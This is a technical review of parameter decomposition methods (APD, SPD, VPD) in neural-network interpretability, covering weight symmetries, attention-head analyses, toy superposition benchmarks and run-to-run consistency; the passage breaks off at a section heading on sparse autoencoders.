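VPD uses AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts each number's step according to the recent size of that number's gradient, so steps tend to be similar in size whether the weight is large or small. A step of 0.001 changes neuron 1's original weights by 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, but the rescaled ones by 0.005 and 1 per cent. Because AdamW treats each coordinate separately, even a rotation changes the path of training; only reordering does not.

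Rescaling the network can also affect where training starts. If the write and read vectors start as independent normal random numbers of equal variance, a rotation leaves their distribution the same, but a rescaling doesn't. VPD then fits the subcomponents to the weights for 400 steps using only squared error, before it applies any other losses. The main training run therefore starts from a point reached by minimizing a loss that rescaling changes. The adversary adjusts only the numbers r_c that set the masks, and these have no coordinates to rewrite.

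If the losses have a single best decomposition, a poor choice of coordinates can only make it harder to find. If several decompositions are about equally good, the coordinates may determine which one training reaches. A direct test would be to decompose a network and a rewritten copy, then check whether the two sets of components match after undoing the rewriting.

### What can be compared across attention heads

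Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some attention behaviours are spread over several heads, although many interpretability studies treat the head as the basic unit of attention. They also argue that VPD can find these behaviours because its subcomponents can span heads. Only part of their evidence depends on the coordinates inside each head.

They start by writing a head's attention score as a sum over pairs of subcomponents. Let x be the vector at the position that attends and y the vector at the position it attends to. Then

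score = Σ_c Σ_c′ (V_Q,c · x) (U_Q,cᵀ R U_K,c′) (V_K,c′ · y),

where V_Q,c is the read vector of a query subcomponent, U_Q,c is the part of its write vector that lies in this head, and V_K,c′ and U_K,c′ are the same for a key subcomponent. R is the rotation that encodes the distance between the positions. Each term is the contribution of one pair, and its middle factor says how strongly the two subcomponents interact at that distance.

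A change of coordinates replaces U_Q,c with MU_Q,c and U_K,c′ with M⁻ᵀU_K,c′, where M must commute with the position rotations. This leaves the middle factor, U_Q,cᵀ R U_K,c′, unchanged, but it can change the lengths of the write vectors. Suppose a head has two dimensions, the query subcomponent writes (1, 0) and the key subcomponent writes (2, 1). Multiplying all queries by 10 and dividing all keys by 10 gives (10, 0) and (0.2, 0.1). Their dot product at distance zero is still 2, but the query's length goes from 1 to 10 and the key's from 2.24 to 0.22.

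Bushnaq and colleagues take two more steps to turn the middle factor into a measure they call static interaction strength. They multiply the factor by the lengths of the two read vectors, which removes the arbitrary scaling between reading and writing. They also multiply it by the sign of each subcomponent's average activation on tokens that need that subcomponent. Otherwise, flipping the signs of a subcomponent's two vectors would make an interaction that raises attention look like one that lowers it.

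To compare heads, they then subtract each head's mean strength and divide by its standard deviation. They argue that differences in scale between heads are irrelevant because each head has its own softmax, but the scale of a head's scores affects how it distributes attention. If one of two positions scores 1 higher than the other, it gets 73 per cent of the attention. Doubling the scores raises this to 88 per cent. Because the scale is also invariant, standardising the strengths removes a real property of the head.

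A head's value matrix W_V can be multiplied by any invertible matrix N if its output matrix W_O is multiplied by N⁻¹, so the lengths of value vectors inside the head can change without affecting what the network computes. The combined matrix W_O W_V stays the same because N and N⁻¹ cancel. The vector that a value subcomponent sends back to the residual stream through a particular head also stays the same, apart from any rotation of the stream itself.

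### Do the subcomponents really span heads?

The model has six heads per layer, each with 128 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues focus on the second layer, where VPD keeps 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents in use. They measured the length of each query and key subcomponent's write vector in each head and found that none of these subcomponents was confined to a single head.

They call this weak evidence that the subcomponents compute something across heads, and it is very weak. Multiplying one head's queries by 10 can make a subcomponent ten times longer in that head. Whether its length is exactly zero doesn't depend on the coordinates, but trained vectors are almost never exactly zero, so we learn little from finding no zeros.

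VPD also encourages subcomponents to span heads, because it stacks the query matrices of all six heads into one matrix with 768 rows. If one head contains the piece u₁vᵀ and another contains u₂vᵀ, the two pieces share the read vector v, so they can merge into one rank-one piece of the stacked matrix. As in the previous section, the importance penalty favours the merger whenever some inputs need both pieces, even if the heads use what they read for unrelated purposes. If Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed each head separately, every subcomponent would have been confined to one head.

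Their ablation experiment is much better evidence. Head 1 of the second layer (counting from 0) gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also favour recent tokens. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent have the largest write vectors of their kind. The query subcomponent is needed at 96.7 per cent of tokens and the key subcomponent at 99.8 per cent. In several heads, the interaction between the two is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at long ones.

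When Bushnaq and colleagues removed this query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on the average attention pattern. The derivation above implies that the result would be the same in any linear rewriting of the network.

The experiment shows that several heads rely on the same read direction to attend to recent tokens, which is a fact about the network, but it doesn't show that the heads carry out one joint computation. The heads in a layer work side by side, and each head's attention depends only on its own part of the query subcomponent. Removing all the parts at once therefore has the same effect on each head's attention as removing them one head at a time. Six separate pieces with the same read vector, one per head, would have given the same result.

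The shared direction may also have a simple explanation. If a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent have roughly constant activations, their contribution to the score depends only on the distance between the two positions, which is enough for a head to prefer recent tokens. Any head could use the same nearly constant direction this way, without coordination between heads.

Bushnaq and colleagues also asked whether these heads move the same information. They compared the directions that the heads' combined value and output matrices read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary more. Without this weighting, two random heads of this size would have a similarity of about 128/897, or 0.14. With it, the read directions were about as similar as those of random matrices or slightly less so, and the write directions were about as similar or slightly more so. The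 heads therefore seem to attend to the same positions but mostly move different information. The comparison uses invariant quantities, but Bushnaq and colleagues describe the effects as weak.

The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common connecting words. The model needs this key subcomponent at 16 per cent of tokens. The interaction appears in nearly every head, but one head can attend to such tokens far back in the text, while others attend only to nearby ones. Since the query subcomponent is almost always active, the key subcomponent determines when this behaviour occurs.

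A third behaviour is much more local. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but the model usually needs it only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, as in "there is a problem". It interacts with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Almost all of its interaction with the first is in head 3, with a little in head 5. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the query subcomponent's write vector is also longest in these two heads. These lengths depend on the coordinates, but the interaction strengths do not, and they support the same conclusion. The behaviour isn't very precise, since a verb may also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

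So VPD doesn't force every behaviour to spread evenly across the heads. All three examples come from the second layer, so the findings still need checking in other layers.

### A constant in the activations

Some rewritings add a fixed vector to the weights instead of multiplying them by a matrix, and the derivation doesn't cover them. Suppose the vector a that enters a layer has the same component k along a unit direction m on every input, so that m · a = k. Then for any vector u, the change

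W → W + umᵀ, b → b − ku

leaves the layer's output the same. The matrix adds ku and the bias takes it away again.

Layer normalisation can produce such a constant exactly. It subtracts the mean, so the coordinates sum to zero, and then usually multiplies coordinate i by a learned gain γᵢ and adds a learned bias βᵢ. If no gain is zero, the output coordinates aᵢ satisfy Σ aᵢ/γᵢ = Σ βᵢ/γᵢ on every input. RMS normalisation, which VPD's language model uses, doesn't subtract the mean and has no such constant built in.

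The rewriting doesn't change the network's outputs, but it can change the decomposition. In SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues never mask the biases, so the term −ku is always present, and the network needs the piece umᵀ on every input to cancel it.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has two inputs, a₁, which is 1 on a tenth of the data and 0 on the rest, and a₂, which is always 1. The neuron's weights are (2, 0) and its bias is 0. We can change the weights to (2, −5) and the bias to 5 without affecting the output.

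| Version | Components | Needed per input, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | 0.1 |
| Rewritten, one component per activation | (2, 0) and (0, −5) | 1.1 |
| Rewritten, a single component | (2, −5) | 1 |

Minimality favours the single component for the rewritten neuron. The original component, which mattered only when the first activation was present, is now part of one that every input needs, because the two pieces write to the same neuron and can merge into one rank-one matrix. In a larger layer with a different choice of u, the other components could stay as they were, and the decomposition would only gain an extra piece that every input needs.

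Decomposing the biases too, as an extra column of the weight matrix, would solve the problem. The rewritten neuron then has the weights (2, −5, 5), which split into (2, 0, 0) and (0, −5, 5). The second piece always returns −5 + 5 = 0, so it can be left out for every input, and the average falls back to 0.1.

Other additions to the weights do no harm. Zhao and colleagues give an example for a matrix W followed by a softmax. Adding the same vector g to every row of W shifts all the scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax's output. The added matrix has rank one, and removing any fraction of it doesn't change the output either. A decomposition can therefore keep all its old components and treat the addition as unneeded. The constant activation causes trouble because the method may remove the addition to the weights but not the matching change to the bias.

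### Symmetries that hold only for particular weights or data

The hidden symmetries of ReLU networks cause a different problem. Many of them hold only for certain weight settings, and masking usually destroys the relation between the weights that makes them work. Ramakrishnan's pair of networks from the first section is a good example. They compute the same function, but the second has the opposite signs on its incoming weights and hidden biases, so each of its neurons is on where its counterpart in the first is off. At the origin, all three neurons of the first network are off, so we can remove any of their outgoing weights without changing the output. The second network is

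ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10,

and at the origin its neurons output 2, 1 and 1. Removing the outgoing weight of the neuron that outputs 2 lowers the network's output from −6 to −8. The input (0, 0) needs none of the outgoing weights in one network and all of them in the other.

The sign flip is a linear operation on the incoming weights, but the two networks give the same outputs only because the three rows of incoming weights add up to zero. Masking one row breaks this condition. Equal outputs on every input therefore don't guarantee equal causal importances unless the masked networks also give the same outputs.

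An even larger class of changes preserves the outputs only on a given dataset. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between symmetries that hold for all inputs, for a subset of them, or for a particular distribution. In the simplest case, described in the first section, a weight acts on a direction in which the data have no component, so the weight can take any value.

If a matrix A returns zero on all the data, we can replace a weight matrix W with W + A, keep the same subcomponents, and add A to the delta component. All the importances stay the same because A doesn't change the network's output on any input in the dataset.

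However, the losses don't require this solution, and the penalty on the size of the delta component discourages it. Suppose a matrix has the rows (2, 3) and (0, 1), and x₂ is zero throughout the data. The subcomponent that writes to the first neuron could have the read vector (2, 0), with the 3 left in the delta component, or it could have the read vector (2, 3). Both work equally well on the data, but the second makes the delta component smaller. Someone who looks only at the read vector (2, 3) would conclude that the subcomponent responds to both features, even though the second feature never occurs. If the weight were −8 instead of 3, the read vector would be (2, −8), and the model would behave the same on the data. An idle subcomponent could also hold the weight without increasing any of VPD's losses.

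It is therefore unwise to interpret the part of a read vector that lies outside the data. A decomposition based on a different dataset could assign that part differently, because the new data might contain inputs that use it. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared attention heads, they weighted directions by how much the data vary along them, which is a sensible precaution.

### The same behaviour from different computations

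Two networks may also agree because they have found different ways to do the same task. For inputs between −10 and 10, both of these networks compute the absolute value of x:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10

In the first network, positive inputs need one neuron and negative inputs need the other. In the second, the neuron ReLU(x + 10) is on for every input above −10. Negative inputs need only this neuron, but positive inputs need both. If positive and negative inputs are equally common, the first network needs one neuron per input and the second needs 1.5 on average.

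A good decomposition should give different components for these networks, because they compute the absolute value differently. If we retrained a network and got the same outputs from new weights, we could not assume that the old components still applied, even after reordering and rescaling. The flipped pair of networks is a harder case. Different neurons are on in each, so one could say that they also compute their function differently, or treat the flip as only a change of notation. APD, SPD and VPD are consistent with the first view, because they evaluate components by what happens when parts of the weights are missing.

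## Tests on small networks whose mechanisms are known

Several decompositions can fit a network equally well, so low losses alone can't show that a method has found the right one. Researchers have therefore tested APD and SPD on small networks where they thought they already knew the right components. A short argument is enough to establish the right components of the simplest network, but researchers still disagree about what the network in the most ambitious test computes.

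### Features in superposition

The simplest test network squeezes a list of features into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Braun and colleagues decomposed one version with 5 features in 2 dimensions and another with 40 features in 10. Bushnaq and colleagues reused both to test SPD, with each feature appearing independently in 5 per cent of inputs. In the smaller network, the columns of W form a regular pentagon.

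Braun and colleagues argue that the true mechanisms are the columns of W. Each component keeps one column and sets the others to zero, so each has rank one and together they sum to W. If only one feature is present, its component alone gives almost the same output as the full network, because the other columns would add only interference that the ReLU removes.

To score a decomposition, we match each column of W to the component whose corresponding column is closest to it in direction. The direction score is the average cosine of the angle between matched columns, and the length score is the average ratio of their lengths. A perfect match scores 1 on both.

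| Network | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | Not recovered | Not recovered | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | Not recovered | Not recovered | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's components point in the right direction but are 7 to 11 per cent too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity penalty, which is higher for larger components, conflicts with the loss for reproducing the output. SPD has no such penalty, and its components have almost exactly the right length.

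A single component equal to the whole of W would get 1.000 on both scores, because all its columns match. SPD can't get these scores this way, because its components are rank-one matrices, whose columns all lie along a single line, and the pentagon has five different directions. For APD, the evidence that the components are separate comes from plots of them, not from the scores.

APD also needed a lot of tuning. Braun and colleagues call training on the smaller network very brittle. They got it to work by computing the attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that didn't help on other networks. SPD needed less tuning and gave the same result with different random seeds. It still used different settings for the two networks, with an importance coefficient of 0.003 and p = 1 for the smaller one, and 0.0001 and p = 2 for the larger.

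### An identity matrix in the middle

Bushnaq and colleagues made the test harder by inserting an identity matrix between the two uses of W:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b).

The identity does the same thing on every input, so it counts as one mechanism, of rank 2 in the smaller network and rank 10 in the larger. SPD's subcomponents have rank one, so it should find 5 + 2 = 7 of them in the smaller network and 40 + 10 = 50 in the larger, and it found exactly these numbers. In the smaller network, SPD started with 20 subcomponents per matrix, and the surplus ones shrank to almost nothing.

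This is a test for feature splitting, because one might imagine a separate piece of the identity for each of the five features. Such pieces do exist. If d₁ to d₅ are unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, then

I = (2/5) Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ.

But on an input along d₁, the first piece returns only 40 per cent of the required output, and the other four must supply the rest. Each input would then need five pieces instead of two.

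As in the earlier identity example, many other pairs have the same sum, so only the sum of SPD's two pieces has a clear meaning. Some pairs do have slightly lower losses. If one feature appears at a time, the split can be chosen so that any two of the five features need only one piece each. This lowers the average number of active pieces from 2 to 1.6 and gives ten equally good splits. If feature 1 is one of the two chosen features, its piece is still also used for features 3, 4 and 5 when the other chosen feature is 2, so it would be wrong to call that piece feature 1's mechanism.

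### More functions than neurons

Braun and colleagues use the term compressed computation for a network that seems to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Their example network receives 100 features with values between −1 and 1, and each feature is present in 1 per cent of the inputs in the SPD experiments. The network should return xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each feature, but it has only 50 ReLU neurons. A fixed random matrix embeds the features in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose reads out the result. The matrix W_in maps the stream to the neurons, and W_out maps their outputs back to the stream.

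The network could give one neuron to each of 50 features and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6, so this naive solution has an average error of 0.083 per feature. The trained network has a lower error and spreads each feature over several neurons, so Braun and colleagues expected one mechanism per feature, or 100 in all.

They checked this by measuring each neuron's contribution to each feature, defined as how strongly the neuron reads the feature times how strongly it writes to the matching output. For every feature, APD found a component that uses the same neurons as the original network, though with smaller contributions. They then removed half of the components at random. The output changed only slightly unless the removed half included components for features present in the input, in which case the errors were large. Some components also carried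 part of a second feature.

SPD matched the contributions much more closely and split W_in into 100 subcomponents, one per feature. The agreement in number is weaker evidence than it seems, because SPD started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix and could not have found more.

APD split W_out into about 100 components, one per feature, while SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that every input needs together, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues had considered both answers possible beforehand. They now think SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a poor choice of k. They have some independent reasons, such as the closer match in neuron contributions, but their judgment of the correct answer relies largely on the results of the method they were testing.

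### Fifty pieces or a hundred

SPD's decomposition of W_out depends on the importance coefficient. Bushnaq and colleagues show results for five values, and only the middle one gives the decomposition they expected. At the two lower values, several subcomponents of W_in count as needed for the same feature. At the two higher values, W_out splits into roughly one subcomponent per feature, the importances fall far below 1, and the reconstruction errors rise. The researchers nevertheless describe SPD as much less sensitive to this coefficient than APD is to k.

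The larger number of pieces can still sum to the original weights. W_out has one row for each of the 100 outputs, and each row can be a separate rank-one piece. These pieces sum to the matrix exactly, even though its rank is at most 50. When only feature 1 is present, the first row produces its output, while the other 99 rows write small amounts to the other outputs. If those small amounts count as needed, an input needs all 100 rows, and a different decomposition into 50 pieces needs fewer. The input needs only one row if the coefficient is high enough to make the small amounts negligible. The preferred decomposition could therefore change from 50 pieces to about 100 without any change in the network.

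Negative masks may also contribute. SPD lets importances fall slightly below zero to keep the gradients from vanishing, so an ablation mask can also be negative. A negative mask flips the sign of a subcomponent's contribution, and the importance penalty does not discourage this.

Suppose two unneeded subcomponents contribute 1 and −0.5 to an output. With masks drawn between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is 0.167. If the second mask can go down to −0.5, the error falls to 0.146, because the second subcomponent now offsets more of what is missing from the first. Subcomponents counted as unneeded can therefore correct the output without penalty, which makes it easier for a decomposition to include extra subcomponents.

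In SPD, however, negative values shrink by a factor of 100 before they reach the mask, so an importance network would have to output −50 to produce a mask of −0.5. Repeating the experiment with masks clipped at zero would show how much of the splitting negative masks cause.

### Does the network really compute 100 functions?

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, argue that the network beats the naive solution for a different reason. They first published the argument in 2025. It starts from the embedding, whose 100 random directions are not quite perpendicular. Passing x through the residual stream and reading it out again therefore gives (I − M)x instead of x, where M is a matrix that mixes the features. The target is x + ReLU(x), so the neurons have to supply the difference:

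ReLU(x) + Mx.

In 1,000 dimensions, the off-diagonal entries of M have a typical size of only 0.03, but the network's advantage over the naive solution depends on them. When Bhagat and colleagues trained the network with M set to zero, it did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs. When they trained a network with M and then continued training without M, its error went straight back to the naive level. Random numbers worked almost as well as the original M, and making them larger reduced the error further, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03.

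A rough calculation shows how adding Mx to the required output can make the neurons' task easier. Suppose one feature is present. The neurons should supply (I + M)x if its value is positive and only Mx if it is negative. With M = 0, I + M scales all directions equally, so any 50 directions are as good as any others, and the error is 0.083. With a random embedding of this size, I + M scales some directions by about 1.5 and others by only about 0.3. Producing output only in the 50 directions with the largest scale factors would reduce the error to about 0.065, even with no output for negative values. Real ReLU neurons may not achieve exactly this, but Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons read and write mostly within those 50 directions.

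The paper does not fully explain the mechanism. Weights constructed from M alone beat the naive solution but not the trained network, which is why the title includes "probably".

The objection undermines the description of each piece as computing one function, because the neurons must also correct the other 99 outputs. APD and SPD may still have split the weights correctly, since W_in can have one piece per feature whatever the neurons do with those features. The objection may also explain why SPD found that every input needs the whole of W_out, because the small amounts written to the other outputs are part of what the network learned to do.

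Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both APD and the critique, has since helped build a replacement. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removes the residual connection, which makes M zero, and trains the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. An error of 0.5 on one output then adds as much to the loss as errors of 0.25 on sixteen outputs, so ignoring half the features is no longer a good way to reduce the loss.

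The resulting network handles all 100 features about equally well. The best solution without superposition that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried has a loss 26 times as high. Each feature switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the largest output was always the second feature's.

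Once each feature's set of neurons is known, three numbers describe the network well: a weight for neurons in the feature's set (0.34 on average), a weight for all other neurons (−0.02) and a scale for the output matrix. A network rebuilt from these has only 1.13 times the original loss. Artificial sets with small overlaps do just as well, so which neurons serve which feature seems to be largely due to chance in training.

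This network is a better test case than the original because its designers worked out its mechanism without parameter decomposition. They plan to try APD and SPD on it but had not reported results by July 2026. W_out will be the interesting part, because the neurons no longer have to correct for M.

### Mechanisms spread over layers

To test whether a component can span layers, Braun and colleagues split the 50 neurons of the compressed-computation network into two layers of 25. The network learned to use neurons in both layers for each feature. APD, starting with 200 components, again found components that matched individual features across both layers, but more components than before combined two features.

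Bushnaq and colleagues repeated this with SPD and added a network with 102 features and 51 neurons in three layers, which had been too difficult for APD. In both networks, the input matrix of each layer split into one subcomponent per feature. The pieces of the output matrices were all needed together, across all layers, so they formed one large component.

| Layers | Features | Neurons per layer | Initial subcomponents per matrix | Importance coefficient | Training steps |
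|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0.00001 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 400 | 0.00001 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 102 | 17 | 500 | 0.000005 | 200,000 |

Unlike in the single-layer test, SPD started with far more subcomponents than it needed, so finding the right number is more impressive. But the results depended on the random seed, possibly because of unlucky starting points. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents made slightly larger neuron contributions than the original weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why.

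SPD and APD are both biased towards mechanisms in a single layer. A feature that uses one rank-one piece in each of two input matrices counts as two pieces in SPD and as a total rank of 2 in APD, even if one layer could do the same computation with a single piece. The objection about M probably applies to these networks too, because they use the same task and the same kind of embedding as the single-layer network.

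### Induction heads and two facts in GPT-2

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) extended SPD to transformers. The original version predicts a subcomponent's importance only from its activation at the current position, so identical activations at different positions in a text get the same importance, even if later tokens use only one of them. Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer so that the prediction can take other positions into account.

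The first test used a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer, trained to copy a token. A marker appears once at a random place in the sequence and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed the first marker. Two steps solve this task. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to that marker, which adds the information that the token follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies it.

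SPD recovered this circuit. It used one subcomponent for each of the query, key and value matrices in the first layer, and one each for the query and key matrices in the second. These five subcomponents were needed almost only at the expected positions, but the first layer's key subcomponent was also needed at about 18 per cent of the other positions. The second layer's value matrix used 11 subcomponents, about five at a time. Christensen and Smith explain that this matrix has to convey which of 128 tokens to copy, and one direction is not enough to distinguish them.

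The theory of induction heads predicts which position attends to which, but it doesn't specify how to divide the value matrix. With 11 subcomponents for 128 tokens, each subcomponent must handle many tokens, and other divisions may work just as well.

The decomposed model reproduced the original model's output almost perfectly, but its attention pattern matched closely only in the second layer. The KL divergence from the original pattern was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. One likely reason is that Christensen and Smith compared outputs only at the final token, so attention at irrelevant positions could change freely.

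They then decomposed GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, using only the sentences "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Two sentences leave most of the weights unused, and a decomposition could use those weights to build a new circuit for the two answers. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith replaced only some of the layers at a time during training, so that no piece could depend on the others being present.

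They found 96 active subcomponents. In the first layer, two were specific to tokens in Kobe Bryant's name and one to "Woods". For each of these, they took the read direction v and the write direction u, both scaled to length 1, and edited the original model:

W → W − (uᵀWv) uvᵀ.

This edit removes everything that W sends from v to u, which may be more than the subcomponent. It sharply reduced the probability of the correct sport for the targeted athlete and had little effect on the other athlete. For Bryant, it worked best when applied to both names. The edited model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

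Christensen and Smith suggest that this may be where the model stores the facts, but they also cite earlier work showing that editing one part of a model can change a fact stored elsewhere. Two sentences are also too few to determine a decomposition of a whole language model. The edits show that the directions matter for these facts, but not that they are the only or best way to divide the weights. Christensen and Smith stress that it is hard to establish the true mechanisms of even small transformers.

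### Why sparse inputs favour one answer

Most of these tests generated the data one feature at a time, which largely explains why they produce the expected answer. As an earlier section showed for a linear layer, inputs with a single nonzero coordinate make the columns of the matrix the only minimal split, provided that no two columns are parallel. In the network with five features, 90 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. With 100 features, each present with 1 per cent probability, the figure is 58 per cent. With 40 features at 5 per cent each, it is 31 per cent, but SPD still recovered the columns. Inputs with several features don't prevent this as long as the features appear in many different combinations and strengths.

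If features tend to occur together, the answer can change. Suppose features 1 and 2 have the columns w₁ and w₂ and are equally common, and whenever they occur together they have the same strength. Write e₁ and e₂ for the directions of the two features in the input. One can split the two columns separately or at a slant:

w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ

w₁(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ + (w₁ + w₂)e₂ᵀ.

In the slanted split, an input with only feature 1 requires only the first piece, an input with both features requires only the second, and an input with only feature 2 requires both pieces. Among inputs with at least one feature, q is the fraction with both.

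| Share with both features | Separate columns | Slanted split |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.03 | 1.03 pieces | 1.49 pieces |
| q = 1/3 | 1.33 pieces | 1.33 pieces |
| q = 0.6 | 1.6 pieces | 1.2 pieces |

When q is above one third, a slanted split is better than the columns. It is not the only best split, because exchanging the two features gives another that is just as good. In the test networks, q was below 0.03 and the strengths varied independently, so the columns were best by a wide margin. The best split therefore depends partly on the data, as it does for the identity matrix.

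For the same reason, recovering the columns gives little evidence about what the network learned in training. An untrained W_in with random columns should also split into one piece per feature on these inputs. Decomposing an untrained W_in would be a useful control, since any difference from the trained network's decomposition would be due to learning.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that any importance coefficient above zero would be enough if unneeded mechanisms had exactly no effect and training had no noise. Interference makes the choice harder in practice, but in the toy networks one can tell from the known mechanisms whether the coefficient is right.

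In the paper introducing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues say that no earlier application of SPD had measured how well the decomposition withstands adversarially chosen masks. The toy results therefore don't show whether the recovered components would pass this stricter test.

For networks whose mechanisms are unknown, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix in a language model, and adjusting the settings until SPD recovers it as a single component. This would reveal when a coefficient's value makes SPD split the identity into too many components. It would be less helpful for rare mechanisms, because the network needs the identity on every input.

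## Whether repeated runs find the same components

In toy networks, researchers could compare the components with an answer they thought they knew. No such answer exists for a language model, but researchers can decompose the same model twice with different random seeds and compare the results. When Bushnaq and colleagues did this with VPD, the two runs agreed far more than they would by chance, but most subcomponents had no close counterpart in the other run.

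### How similar two runs are

The comparison uses the cosine similarity of two vectors, cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For each vector aᵢ from the first run, one finds the most similar vector from the second run, and then averages over all n vectors:

mean max cosine similarity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ).

Bushnaq and colleagues had already used this measure on SPD's toy networks to compute the direction scores in the previous section. One of the two sets they compared was the known answer, whereas here both sets come from the method being tested.

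| VPD, compared across seeds | After training | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Write vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Grouped components | 0.32 | not reported |

The whole subcomponents score lower than their vectors because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is a product:

cos(U₁V₁ᵀ, U₂V₂ᵀ) = cos(U₁, U₂) · cos(V₁, V₂).

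If both vectors lie 60 degrees from their counterparts, each cosine is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. A subcomponent affects the network only through the matrix UVᵀ, so the average of 0.28 is the more relevant figure. If a close match means a similarity of 0.7 or more, as it does in several studies, at most 40 per cent of the subcomponents can have one, because otherwise the average would be above 0.28.

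Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same test on transcoders. A transcoder is a wide layer trained to imitate one of the model's neuron layers, with few of its units active at a time. Its hidden units, called latents, take the place of components. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can write to several layers.

| Transcoders, compared across seeds | Trained end to end | Trained on local activations |
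|---|---|---|
| Per-layer | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer | 0.35 | 0.61 |

End-to-end transcoders, like VPD, are trained to match the model's final output. VPD's read and write vectors are slightly more consistent than the latents of these transcoders. The figure of 0.28 looks worse, but each latent also has a read vector and a write vector. If the transcoder scores use only one of the two, the fair comparison is with 0.48 and 0.52.

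Transcoders are much more consistent across runs than VPD when they are trained on local activations, as they usually are. A local loss penalises errors in every coordinate of a layer's output, including parts that hardly affect the model's predictions, so it constrains the solution more. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want VPD to reproduce those parts, which they regard as noise from superposition. VPD still comes fairly close to doing so, with a mean squared error on hidden activations of 0.41, compared with 0.33 when they minimise that error directly.

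The gap between 0.44 and 0.81 comes from changing the training target while keeping the same kind of transcoder and the same model. Agreement between seeds therefore depends heavily on how tightly the loss constrains the solution, and a loss can constrain it tightly without capturing how the network computes its output.

### What the average leaves out

An average of 0.28 could arise in very different ways. Every subcomponent might have a best match of only 0.28, which would account for just 8 per cent of its squared size. Or 27 per cent of the subcomponents might have perfect matches while the rest agree only by chance. The second case would be much more encouraging, especially if the matched subcomponents accounted for most of the network's computation.

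Idle subcomponents could also lower the average. VPD's main run used about 26 per cent of its 38,912 subcomponents, and the description of the seed test doesn't mention leaving out the others. If the idle ones agreed only by chance, the average would be 0.27 even with a perfect match for every subcomponent in use. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because a later test compared only subcomponents in use and also found low similarity between runs.

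Sign flips are a further problem for the single-vector scores. Flipping the signs of both U and V leaves the subcomponent unchanged but turns a cosine of 1 into −1. If the comparison uses plain cosines, two identical decompositions with randomly assigned signs would score only about 0.57 on their write vectors. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this by taking absolute values. It also reports a stricter count, in which a feature is shared only if its read and write vectors both match the same partner. For whole subcomponents the two sign changes cancel, so sign flips can't explain the 0.28.

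The runs may instead find the same mechanisms but split them differently. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix can be split along the axes or along the diagonals. Both pairs of pieces sum to the same matrix, but the best cosine similarity between the two splits is 0.71 for the write vectors and 0.5 for the whole pieces. The similarity falls as the number of dimensions grows. If two runs split the identity on 768 coordinates along randomly rotated axes, their pieces would typically have a best similarity of about 0.015. That is barely above the score of untrained subcomponents, even though both runs found the same mechanism.

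Grouping should help here, because pieces that every input needs together belong in one component, but it raises VPD's score only from 0.28 to 0.32. The grouping algorithm makes random choices, so it can also lower the score by grouping the same subcomponents differently in each run. If both runs find the same two perpendicular subcomponents of equal size but only one run merges them, the merged component has a similarity of only 0.71 with either piece. The small improvement therefore doesn't show how often the runs split the same mechanism differently.

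### Shared subspaces in sparse autoencoders

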